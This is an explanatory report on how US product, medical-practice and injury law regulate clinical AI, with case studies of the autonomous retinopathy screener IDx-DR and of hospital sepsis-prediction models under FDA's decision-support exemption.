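# How the law regulates clinical AI, and whether it can constrain highly capable medical AI

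## How the law regulates medical products, medical practice and medical harm

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning to help diagnose, treat or monitor patients, or to do some of that work without a clinician. Hospitals use it to read scans and to spot patients who are deteriorating, and members of the public ask chatbots about their symptoms. Congress has passed no general statute on clinical AI. Instead, three older bodies of law apply, which lawmakers and judges developed for other purposes. Federal law governs medical products and the companies that sell them, state law governs the people who practise medicine, and injury law, which also comes mostly from the states, determines who pays when a patient is harmed.

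One example can illustrate all of this. A clinic buys a program that reads a patient's record, including diagnoses, laboratory results and current prescriptions, and recommends a drug. For a patient with high blood pressure, the program recommends an ACE inhibitor, a cheap and common drug that lowers blood pressure but can raise potassium in the blood. A doctor reads the recommendation and decides whether to prescribe the drug. If the maker advertises the program differently, or if the clinic removes the doctor from the process, the legal position changes substantially.

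### Product law: what counts as a device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and "device" covers far more than hardware. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions; generally*, a device is an instrument, machine, implant or similar article, including any component or accessory, that meets one of three conditions:

- an official US drug compendium lists it;
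- its maker intends it for diagnosing a disease or other condition, or for curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease; or
- its maker intends it to affect the structure or a function of the body.

To distinguish devices from drugs, Congress added that a device does not achieve its main purpose through chemical action in or on the body or by being metabolised.

Congress also excluded some software from the definition. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists software for running a health care facility, encouraging a healthy lifestyle unrelated to disease, keeping patient records, and storing or displaying certain data. Clinical decision support software, which gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's care, is also excluded if it meets specific criteria, and the clinic's program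 might qualify.

The FDA regulates products that meet the device definition, not AI as such. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for the agency's outside advisers, applies that principle to generative AI (models that produce new text, images or other content). Whether the agency oversees such a product depends on whether it meets the definition, not on how sophisticated the model is. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank, gives an example close to the clinic's program: a tool that only transcribes clinical notes probably falls outside FDA oversight, but if the same software also suggests treatments, the FDA could regulate that function as a device.

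Under the same principle, the FDA does not regulate most foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other developers build products. The FDA has observed that the developers of these models generally do not intend them for a medical purpose, so it regulates the company that builds the medical application. That company is responsible for the safety of the finished device, even though it may know little about how the underlying model was built or when its supplier will change it.

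### Intended use

Much therefore depends on a product's purpose. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning of intended uses* (2021) defines intended use as the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling. Evidence of that intent can come from labels, advertisements, spoken statements, the product's design, or the circumstances in which the company distributes it. Because the test is objective, if the maker of the clinic's program prints "for record-keeping only" on the packaging while its sales staff tell clinics that it picks the right drug, picking drugs is still an intended use.

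The regulation also allows an inference of intent when a company knows that people use its product for something it never advertised. Under an exception, a firm does not acquire a new intended use merely because it knows that health care providers use its device in an unapproved way. But the exception covers only devices that the FDA has already authorised or has exempted from premarket notification. By its terms, it does not protect the developer of a general-purpose chatbot that the FDA has neither authorised nor exempted.

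Regulating a product by its intended use works best when the maker can predict what the product will do, which is harder with generative AI. The FDA asked its advisers to imagine an app that tells users whether a herb and a drug are known to interact. The agency generally leaves such an app alone because the risk is low. But if a generative model runs the app, it might also direct the user to a different treatment, which would be a new device function that nobody planned. In the agency's other example, a program meant to summarise a consultation invents a diagnosis that the doctor never raised. In both cases the product departs from the intended use on its label.

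Even when a product is plainly a device, the FDA may decide not to enforce the requirements that apply to it. The agency uses this enforcement discretion for low-risk software. One example in the FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) is an app that offers a "skill of the day" to psychiatric patients who feel anxious. Its maker needs no authorisation for now, though the agency could change its policy.

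### The three risk classes

For devices that the FDA does oversee, the risk class determines how much the maker has to prove. The U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use* creates three classes. For Class I devices, general controls, such as registering with the FDA, reporting injuries and following good manufacturing practice, are enough to give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. The FDA's *Regulatory Controls* illustrates these controls with the manual toothbrush. Class II devices also need special controls, such as performance standards, patient registries or surveillance after sale, and the FDA knows enough about the devices to write them. Class III is for devices that the FDA lacks the information to place in a lower class and that support life, are of substantial importance in preventing impairment of health, or present a potential unreasonable risk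 of illness or injury.

People usually call the classes low, moderate and high risk. These labels are roughly right, although official descriptions differ. The FDA labels Class II "moderate to high risk", while the Congressional Research Service calls it moderate. The labels also leave out a part of the statutory test that is important for AI. A device's class depends partly on how dangerous it is and partly on whether regulators know how to control the danger, so a device can be placed in a higher class because too little is known about it.

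A device can also fall into Class III because it is new, since any type that was not on the market before 28 May 1976 starts there automatically. A wholly new kind of drug recommender therefore starts with the heaviest burden of proof, and its maker must either meet that burden or get the device moved to a lower class.

### Three routes to market

510(k) clearance, named after a section of the Act, is the usual way down. The maker must show that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, meaning a device already legally on the market. The U.S. Code sets out the comparison in steps:

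1. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate.
2. If it also has the same technological characteristics, it is equivalent.
3. If its technology differs, the maker must submit information, with clinical data where the FDA thinks them necessary, showing that the device is as safe and effective as one legally on the market. The difference must also raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

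The FDA may request only the minimum information it needs to make this comparison. The maker of the clinic's program would look for an earlier product that recommends drugs for high blood pressure. An earlier product that only charts blood pressure would probably fail at the first step. A generative product may have trouble at the third step, because the FDA thought generative AI would likely raise different questions of safety and effectiveness than a non-generative predicate does.

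This route is weak at preventing misuse. FDA reviewers must take the intended use from the label that the maker proposes. If they think people are reasonably likely to use the device for something else, and that this could cause harm, they can require a statement about that use in the labelling. But they must still clear the device if it otherwise passes the comparison. A labelling statement does little to restrain a program that will respond to whatever a user types.

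De Novo classification is for a new kind of device with low or moderate risk and no predicate. The maker asks the FDA to place the device in Class I or II and explains why the controls for that class would be adequate. For Class II, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the maker to propose special controls and describe how they would provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. The statute gives the FDA 120 days to decide. The FDA can refuse to take up a request if it finds a usable predicate, if the risk is too high, or if nobody can devise controls that would contain the risk. A successful device becomes a predicate, so competitors can follow with a 510(k) under terms that the first company did much to set.

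Premarket approval is the strictest route and applies to high-risk devices that stay in Class III. The maker has to show that the device is safe and effective in its own right, rather than equivalent to an older product. The evidence normally comes from well-controlled investigations, including at least one clinical study where appropriate, although the FDA may accept other valid scientific evidence. The agency weighs probable benefit against probable risk for the patients and conditions of use given in the labelling. For a drug recommender, the evidence could come from a trial that compares patients whose doctors use the program with patients whose doctors don't, and measures outcomes including blood pressure and dangerous potassium levels.

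Few AI products have gone through anything like that. The Congressional Research Service reported in June 2026 that the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices since 1995, most of them through 510(k) clearance and the majority in radiology, cardiology and neurology. For 510(k) clearance, the maker compares its device with an older one. That comparison can be a sound basis for selling an image-analysis tool, but it doesn't show that patients do better.

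Under all three routes, the FDA also judges a device at a single point in time, which suits a hip implant better than software that its maker updates every few weeks. Congress relaxed this approach in 2022 by permitting predetermined change control plans, in which the maker lists future changes and the tests for each. Once the FDA authorises the plan, changes that stay within it need no new submission.

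### Practice law: who may prescribe

The legal power to prescribe comes from the states, so a drug recommender could have every FDA authorisation and still lack that power. Each state has a medical practice act, which typically defines the practice of medicine to include diagnosing, treating and prescribing, and makes it an offence to do these things without a licence. A state board checks an applicant's education, training and examination results before issuing a licence. It also investigates complaints and can restrict, suspend or revoke the licence of a clinician who practises badly.

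The licence comes with a scope of practice, the set of clinical acts that its holder may perform. A physician's scope is very broad. Nurse practitioners can prescribe independently in some states but need an agreement with a physician in others. States change these boundaries over time, and politics influences them as much as safety does.

Federal law relies on this system. Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner licensed by law to administer it, and state law mostly determines who that is. The FDA similarly describes prescription devices as safe to use only under the supervision of a licensed practitioner, so its finding that such a device is safe assumes this supervision.

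The FDA has little control over how a doctor uses the device. The U.S. Code's *Practice of medicine* (2024) preserves practitioners' authority to prescribe or administer any legally marketed device for any condition, within a legitimate practitioner-patient relationship. If the FDA clears the clinic's program for adults, a doctor may still consult it about a fifteen-year-old. The maker is not allowed to promote that use, and the FDA can restrict how the maker sells and labels the program.

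Courts have enforced this division. *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2022), a case note from the Food and Drug Law Institute, concerns an FDA ban on electric shock devices that applied only to their use in stopping patients from injuring themselves or others. The agency argued that a banned device is no longer legally marketed, and that it would be peculiar if it could ban a device completely but could not limit the ban to the dangerous use. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in 2021 and threw out the ban, holding that Congress had left the off-label use of devices to physicians. Congress changed the banning provision in December 2022 so that the FDA can ban a device for one use and still allow others, but the broader protection for medical practice remains.

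As long as a doctor signs the prescription, the FDA checks the tool and the state checks the doctor who uses it. If the clinic lets the program issue prescriptions itself, the FDA can still review it as a product, but clearance would not make it a practitioner licensed by law. A state board licenses human beings. It has no examination for software and cannot discipline a program by suspending a licence it does not hold. The board could pursue the company for practising medicine without a licence, which might stop the service but would not assess the quality of the prescriptions.

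Doctors constantly depart from a product's label, because patients rarely match the population in a trial. Federal law protects this practice for health care practitioners, but not for a program acting alone. The program's maker must either confine it to the labelled use, which makes it much narrower than a doctor, or seek authorisation for a use so broad that it would be very hard to test.

This gap is real but easy to overstate, because the FDA has long experience with closed-loop devices, which measure something in the body and adjust treatment without waiting for a clinician. An automated insulin pump is one example, but it only varies the dose of a drug that a clinician has already chosen for the patient. Choosing the drug is closer to the practice of medicine as state law defines it. The Congressional Research Service notes that some people would regulate generative AI more like a health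 care provider than a device, while others think the FDA's existing powers are adequate.

### Injury law: who pays

Product and practice law mostly operate before a patient is treated, while injury law operates afterwards and doesn't require anyone to apply for approval. Suppose the patient's potassium was already dangerously high and the result was in the record, but the program recommended the ACE inhibitor. The doctor prescribed it, and the patient's heart stopped. The patient survived with brain damage and sued.

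A patient suing for negligence must prove four elements. First, the defendant owed the patient a duty of care, as a treating doctor does. Second, the defendant breached that duty, which for a clinician means falling below the standard of care, the conduct expected of a reasonably competent clinician in the same position. Third, the breach caused the injury, meaning that the injury would not have happened without it and that harm of that kind was foreseeable. Fourth, the patient suffered actual damage. Here the argument would centre on breach. A competent doctor checks potassium before starting an ACE inhibitor, and the software's recommendation is not an obvious excuse for failing to do so, though courts have yet to settle how far a doctor may rely on a program like this one. The patient could also sue the clinic for negligence, for example for introducing the program without training anyone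 to use it, or sue the maker for careless testing.

To win a product defect claim against a maker or seller, the patient must prove that the product was defective when it left the defendant's control and that the defect caused the injury. American courts generally recognise three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design, such as a bad batch of tablets, and the maker is liable for it even if it was careful. A design defect makes the whole product line unreasonably dangerous, and in many states the patient must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. A warning defect is a failure to give adequate instructions or warnings about foreseeable risks. Copies of a program are normally identical, so the patient in this case would argue design (the program should have blocked the drug when potassium was high) or warnings (the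 maker should have disclosed that the program sometimes overlooks laboratory results). Proving a better design is harder with a neural network, because no single line of code produced the error. The maker may also argue that software is not a "product", a point on which courts have differed, or that federal law displaces the claim (preemption).

If the program had prescribed alone, the patient could not have sued the most obvious defendant, a treating doctor whose conduct a court could compare with that of other doctors. The patient would have had to sue the clinic that deployed the program or the company that made it.

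### Autonomy, superintelligence and three questions

Autonomous clinical AI is a system whose decision takes effect for a patient before any clinician has reviewed that case. A program that prescribes drugs is still autonomous if a doctor audits a sample of its prescriptions every Friday, because patients have already taken the drugs by then. It is not autonomous if a doctor approves each prescription beforehand, even after a two-second glance, though such a brief review may do little to protect patients. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which is known as automation bias, and a legal requirement for human review does not eliminate this tendency.

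Medical superintelligence, a developers' term with no settled legal meaning, is AI that outperforms the best clinicians across most of medicine. Such a system would not necessarily be autonomous. It could surpass every specialist and still be limited to giving advice, while an insulin pump acts alone despite its very limited abilities. Device law has no separate class for exceptionally capable systems, so a maker would have to use the ordinary regulatory routes, with an intended use covering much of medicine. The FDA has acknowledged that diagnosis across broad areas of medicine, or care delivered with no professional oversight, will need new kinds of evidence. In August 2026, when the agency sought public comment on generative AI devices, its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* left open whether its existing legal powers would be enough.

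Products differ so much that the simplest way to compare them is to put the same three questions to each:

1. **Who must give permission?** It may be the FDA, a state, both or neither. A company can also reach patients because a regulator has chosen not to enforce a rule, which is a much less secure position than having an authorisation.
2. **What evidence does the law require?** A comparison with an older device, a trial in patients and a promise to report problems later are very different things, and so are evidence that a program gives correct answers and evidence that patients benefit from them.
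3. **Who answers for harm?** The candidates are the clinician, the institution that deployed the system and the company that made it. Sometimes each has a plausible argument that it was one of the others, and the patient goes uncompensated.

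## The first diagnostic AI authorised to work without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, is the main cause of blindness among working-age adults in the United States. Treatment works best when doctors find the damage early, but many patients never have their eyes checked. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that fewer than half of patients keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations.

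IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, allows the test to be done in the primary care clinics that these patients already visit. The FDA authorised it on 11 April 2018. It was the first AI in any field of medicine that the agency allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image. The company, IDx (now Digital Diagnostics), applied for De Novo classification, and the FDA granted it in 89 days.

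### How the test works

1. A member of the clinic's staff photographs the retina with one particular camera, the Topcon NW400, taking two images of each eye.
2. Software on the company's server checks within seconds whether the images cover the right area and are good enough to analyse. If they aren't, the operator tries again. In the trial, operators who failed three times gave the patient drops to widen the pupils and then had three more attempts.
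3. The diagnostic program searches the images for signs of retinopathy, such as tiny bulges in the vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. It has a separate detector for each sign, and another algorithm combines their findings.
4. The clinic receives one of two results, which ACP's *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018) gives in full. Either the program has detected more than mild retinopathy and the patient should see an eye care professional, or it has not and the patient should be screened again in 12 months.

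No specialist reads the images, but a doctor is still involved because IDx-DR is a prescription device. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, an online copy of the FDA's decision summary, includes a label warning that physicians should review the result and advise patients about referral. IDx-DR is therefore autonomous only in the sense that the software makes the diagnosis alone. A licensed clinician, who often could not check the diagnosis against the photographs, then acts on it. This arrangement probably avoids most of the state licensing problems that a program issuing prescriptions would face.

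### The trial

IDx had to show that the system worked in ordinary clinics. Between January and July 2017, its trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care practices. Existing staff who had never photographed an eye operated the cameras after four hours of training. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software before enrolment began and denied the company access to the results until the trial ended.

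A certified photographer then took a second, much better set of images of each participant's eyes, including a scan that measures the thickness of the retina. Three readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, which has long graded eye images for clinical trials, scored the photographs without seeing the software's output. The trial treated their majority grade as the correct answer, or reference standard. Participants counted as diseased if either eye had macular oedema, a swelling of the central retina, or more than mild retinopathy.

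Of the 892 participants who completed the procedures, 819 had usable results from both the software and the readers:

| Software's result | Readers found disease | Readers found no disease |
|---|---|---|
| Refer | 173 | 65 |
| Rescreen in 12 months | 25 | 556 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom a test correctly identifies, here 173 of 198, or 87.4%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly identifies as negative, here 556 of 621, or 89.5%. The usually cited figures, 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, come from a statistical model that adjusts for the extra patients with poorly controlled blood sugar whom the investigators recruited to be sure of finding enough disease.

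Both figures beat the targets that IDx had discussed with the FDA, 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, but sensitivity did so only narrowly. The confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, and the formal hypothesis test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%. The software flagged all 16 patients with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form, but missed 3 of the 19 whose scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina.

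An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the trial's tougher reference standard, because the readers had sharper photographs covering more than twice as much of the retina. If the company had been allowed to submit only the laboratory result, the reported sensitivity would have been about ten percentage points higher.

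The trial did not track whether patients went to the specialist or kept their sight. The FDA inferred those benefits from what doctors already knew about early treatment, and it judged the harm from errors to be low. Retinopathy progresses slowly, so the next screening may catch a missed case. A false alarm only sends a patient to an eye examination that was due anyway. The agency also expected annual eye examinations to pick up some missed cases. This expectation is the weak part of its reasoning, because the product exists largely for patients who skip those examinations, and a reassuring result gives them another reason to do so.

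### The special controls

With the authorisation, the FDA created a new Class II device type (retinal diagnostic software) and set six special controls that also apply to later products of that type. The regulation is in eCFR's *Title 21*, the government's online edition of its food and drug regulations.

1. The maker must document the software and its algorithm, starting from a full analysis of hazards, and must plan for cyberattacks and component failures. This guards against wrong reports caused by bugs, intrusions or breakdowns.
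2. The maker must supply clinical data on accuracy under the expected conditions of use, and must measure how much results vary between operators and cameras. This guards against a program that performs well only in a laboratory.
3. The maker must provide training in taking good images, because a poor photograph can hide disease.
4. The maker must test whether that training works, since clinics will give the camera to novices.
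5. The maker needs a protocol stating how large a technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This guards against an update that alters the error rate unnoticed. Under IDx's protocol, which predates predetermined change control plans, a change of that size requires a new 510(k).
6. The label must report the accuracy of each output and warn that the result is only a screening diagnosis, that the patient needs follow-up care and that the device does not look for other diseases. This guards against false reassurance. In the trial the software did not flag 6 of 11 participants with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma.

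The second control matters most for competitors, which can use IDx-DR as a predicate but must still give the FDA clinical data. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of a rival product, AEYE-DS, with more than 1,200 patients in total. A 510(k) can therefore rest on substantial evidence if the first device of its type set a high standard.

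Updates can need much less evidence. The FDA cleared a revised IDx-DR in 2021 based on software and usability tests, and the record on Innolitics cites the original trial for clinical evidence. Digital Diagnostics ran a new study at eight primary care sites for a bigger change, a version with a cheaper handheld camera that captures less of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (2024) describes that study.

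### Who pays for errors, and who pays for the test

None of the six controls covers compensation for a patient whose disease the software misses. Instead, the maker agreed by contract to accept liability that would otherwise fall on clinicians. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) calls the arrangement innovative but exceptional.

A family doctor who can't read a retinal photograph has no good way to catch the software's mistakes, and would be reluctant to buy it while remaining responsible for those mistakes. If the company accepts liability, it removes that objection and has a financial reason to keep errors down. But a contract between a company and a clinic does not bind the patient, who can still sue the doctor. A promise to cover the software's errors also would not naturally extend to a clinic that forgot to pass on a referral. The promise is worth only as much as the company's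 assets and insurance, and the FDA's regulation does not oblige a competitor to match it.

Clinics also needed someone to pay for the test, and arranging this took longer than authorisation. *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2022) describes the steps between authorisation and payment. The American Diabetes Association supported autonomous AI for the eye examination in its 2020 standards of care. The National Committee for Quality Assurance, which assesses the performance of health plans, then let an AI test count towards its measure for diabetic eye examinations, so insurers had their own reason to want the test used.

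A billing code for automated retinal analysis, 92229, took effect in 2021. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, at first let its regional contractors set the price. Digital Diagnostics announced the first national payment for doctors' offices under the 2022 rules. *Paying for artificial intelligence in medicine* (2022) explains that Medicare builds its fees from physician work, practice expenses and liability insurance. This made setting the price awkward, because the main cost was software that replaced the physician's work. Medicare used the price of another eye service instead. Optos' *2026 retinal imaging cpt codes and rates* lists the national rate at $46.76, compared with $30.39 when a doctor interprets the images remotely.

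Even with payment, uptake has been slow. The maker reports use in more than 1,000 clinics, but *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* cites an analysis in which fewer than 5% of patients with diabetes had AI screening between 2019 and 2023. Only two machine-learning algorithms, including IDx-DR, had a permanent billing code by December 2024, according to *Reimbursement in the age of generalist radiology artificial intelligence*.

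### How typical is IDx-DR?

IDx-DR reached the market through De Novo classification, which is unusual for AI devices. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 devices on the FDA's list in September 2026. Nearly all of them came through 510(k). AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, a news report on a July 2026 study, gives the 510(k) total as 1,376 of the 1,430 devices authorised by the end of 2025, or 96%. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that 36 of the 1,247 devices on an earlier list had used De Novo classification.

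Prospective trials are also rare. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public FDA documents for 903 devices. The documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices, stated that there had been none for 218, and did not include this information for the rest. Only 53 of the studies were identifiably prospective, 12 of them randomised. The true number of prospective studies may be higher, because the documents did not describe the design of about half of the reported studies.

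Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found registered trials for 34 of the 1,357 devices, and only three trials whose main endpoint was a patient outcome, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Their search covered only trials linked from FDA summaries, so it must have missed some. Their definition also excludes IDx-DR's trial, which measured diagnostic accuracy. Accuracy is a reasonable substitute for patient outcomes when an effective treatment follows from the diagnosis, as it does for retinopathy, but a much weaker one when nobody knows what doctors will do with the output.

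Recalls give some evidence of what happens after authorisation, although a recalled device may be corrected rather than removed from the market. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) linked 60 of 950 devices to 182 recalls, most of them for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices overall. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall.

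*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had studied. Companies had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one, but the difference shrank and became uncertain after adjustment for other features. Whether the product included hardware mattered more, with a recall rate of 12.1% for devices that combined software with equipment and 2.1% for software alone. These studies can't establish that missing evidence leads to recalls, though it may well do so. A low recall rate also doesn't prove that software is safe, since a clinic may never notice that a program is missing cases.

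### One question or thousands

The De Novo route worked well for IDx-DR because the product answers one yes-or-no question, experts can agree on the right answer, and there is usually time to correct a mistake. The trial's designers calculated that they needed 149 participants with the disease and 682 without it. Samples of that size could give a usable estimate of two error rates, for one disease, with one camera, in adults with no earlier diagnosis.

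A system that answered a thousand medical questions would need a thousand such estimates. Trials could share participants, but rare diseases would still require large numbers of them. To find 149 patients with a condition that affects one person in a thousand, investigators would have to examine about 149,000 people. Many questions also lack a reference standard. Three trained readers can settle whether a photograph shows bleeding, but good doctors may disagree about whether a frail patient should start a new drug, and it may take years to find out who was right.

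Nobody can list in advance every question a generative AI will be asked. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA raised this problem again in August 2026. A maker could break the system into narrow functions and test each one, but the system would lose much of what makes it useful. Or the FDA could test a sample of tasks and infer competence at the rest, as examiners do with doctors. That inference is only safe if the system's errors on untested tasks resemble its errors on tested ones, and IDx-DR's special controls include no method for checking whether they do.

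## Hospital sepsis alerts and the exemption for decision support software

IDx had to test its retinal software in clinics before selling it, but the Epic Sepsis Model reached hundreds of American hospitals before outside researchers tested it.

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, also occur in many milder illnesses. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records to more than half of US hospitals, released a model for predicting sepsis. Every 15 minutes the model calculates a risk score from data in the patient's record, and it alerts staff when the score passes a threshold the hospital chose. According to the trade news site MedTech Dive, the FDA did not authorise any AI tool for predicting sepsis until April 2024, so for years hospitals relied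 on products like this one without a federal check on their accuracy.

### The 2021 test at Michigan

Researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, compared the model's scores with patient outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

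Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported that the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83% at the alert threshold examined. About 7% of the hospital stays involved sepsis. In 1,000 admissions, about 70 patients would have sepsis, and the model would flag 23 of them and miss 47. It would also flag about 158 of the 930 patients without sepsis, so staff would have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The benefit would be smaller than the 23 correct alerts suggest, because doctors would already have given timely antibiotics to all but about five of those patients.

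The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap between the researchers' result and Epic's to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated onset to when a clinician intervened. It therefore built a model to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, thought this definition was of little use to hospitals or patients, though he did not call Epic's analysis wrong.

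A later study of 77,000 adults at the same hospital system supported this explanation. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes how the researchers limited the data to what was available before clinicians acted. When they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, accuracy fell to about 53%, according to HealthITAnalytics. The model was therefore barely better than chance at the stage when an early warning is most useful.

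The tool also performed poorly at some hospitals other than Michigan. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests. The tool was therefore reasonably good at some hospitals and useless at others, and a hospital could not tell which was true for it without running its own study.

### The revised model and the authorised tools

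Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version beat the old one at every site. But when the researchers set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The study did not examine whether the alerts saved lives. Epic told the researchers that 95 health care organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version in August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the original.

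Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, without showing clinicians the scores. Among the same 198,494 encounters, they counted 5,832 cases of sepsis under a definition common in research and 2,366 under one based on Medicare's quality measure. The AUC also varied with the definition, from 0.85 to 0.94. A company can therefore make its model look more accurate by choosing which definition of sepsis to use.

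Some companies did seek FDA authorization. In April 2024, the agency granted De Novo classification to Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore for use in patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture (FDA, 2024). The special controls require makers of later products of this type to test them clinically on data separate from the training data and to justify their method for deciding which patients had sepsis. Makers must also show that users can interpret the results safely, and must monitor performance after sale.

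ImmunoScore then served as the predicate for Bayesian Health's sepsis tool, which the FDA (2026) cleared on 30 April 2026. The tool continuously monitors all adult patients in acute care, including those not suspected of having sepsis. In a study of 7,732 encounters at four hospitals, it flagged 185 of 233 septic patients (a sensitivity of 79.4%) and did not flag 89.5% of the others. The company had aimed for the lower end of the confidence interval for each figure to exceed 80%. Sensitivity missed that goal, with a lower end of 74.2%, but the FDA cleared the device based on the evidence as a whole.

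The table shows three of these results per 1,000 encounters. The figures for Epic's second version come from Michigan and use the threshold at which it catches 60% of cases.

| Tool | Patients with sepsis | Flagged | Missed | False alerts | Patients flagged per case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic, first version | 70 | 23 | 47 | 158 | 8 |
| Epic, second version | 41 | 25 | 16 | 163 | 8 |
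| Bayesian Health | 30 | 24 | 6 | 101 | 5 |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the studies defined sepsis differently and excluded different patients. At Michigan, for example, the test of the second version left out 30% of septic patients, who met the definition within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available. Still, FDA review clearly did not eliminate false alerts. Bayesian Health's product can flag the same patient repeatedly, and only 11.7% of its individual flags were correct. The review did produce a public record of the error rates, including a missed target, and a duty to keep measuring them, while hospitals that bought Epic's first version had neither.

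### The four criteria

The best legal argument for selling a sepsis alert without FDA review relies on an exemption that Congress created in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. The exemption, section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, removes some clinical decision support software from the definition of a device. The software must meet four criteria, which the FDA interprets in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

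1. The maker must not intend the software to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes readings from the body. A sepsis alert can pass if it uses ordinary laboratory results and occasional vital signs, which the FDA treats as medical information. A continuous stream of readings is a pattern. The FDA also sees a pattern in hourly pulse and oxygen measurements, so a sepsis model that tracks vital signs that closely might fail.
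2. The software must display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as guidelines and published studies. A sepsis alert normally passes, because it uses facts such as age, diagnoses and test results. The FDA also expects well-accepted sources to support the relevance of each input.
3. The software must support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease. A sepsis alert does go to professionals, but the FDA does not accept a specific diagnosis or directive as a recommendation. In its view, a list of possible diagnoses passes and an alarm for one disease fails.
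4. The software must enable the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. The FDA thinks software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails this test, because the user is unlikely to have time for a review. A sepsis alert fails for that reason.

The FDA therefore lists an alarm that uses a patient's medical information to warn of sepsis or stroke as an example of a device. But its guidance doesn't bind companies or courts. A company could argue that "this patient may have sepsis" is a recommendation in the ordinary sense of the word, and that the statute doesn't mention urgency.

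Even software that meets all four criteria can lose the exemption. It remains a device if it meets the statutory test for Class III. After notice and public comment, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can also bring a software function back under device law by finding that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### From the 2022 guidance to the 2026 guidance

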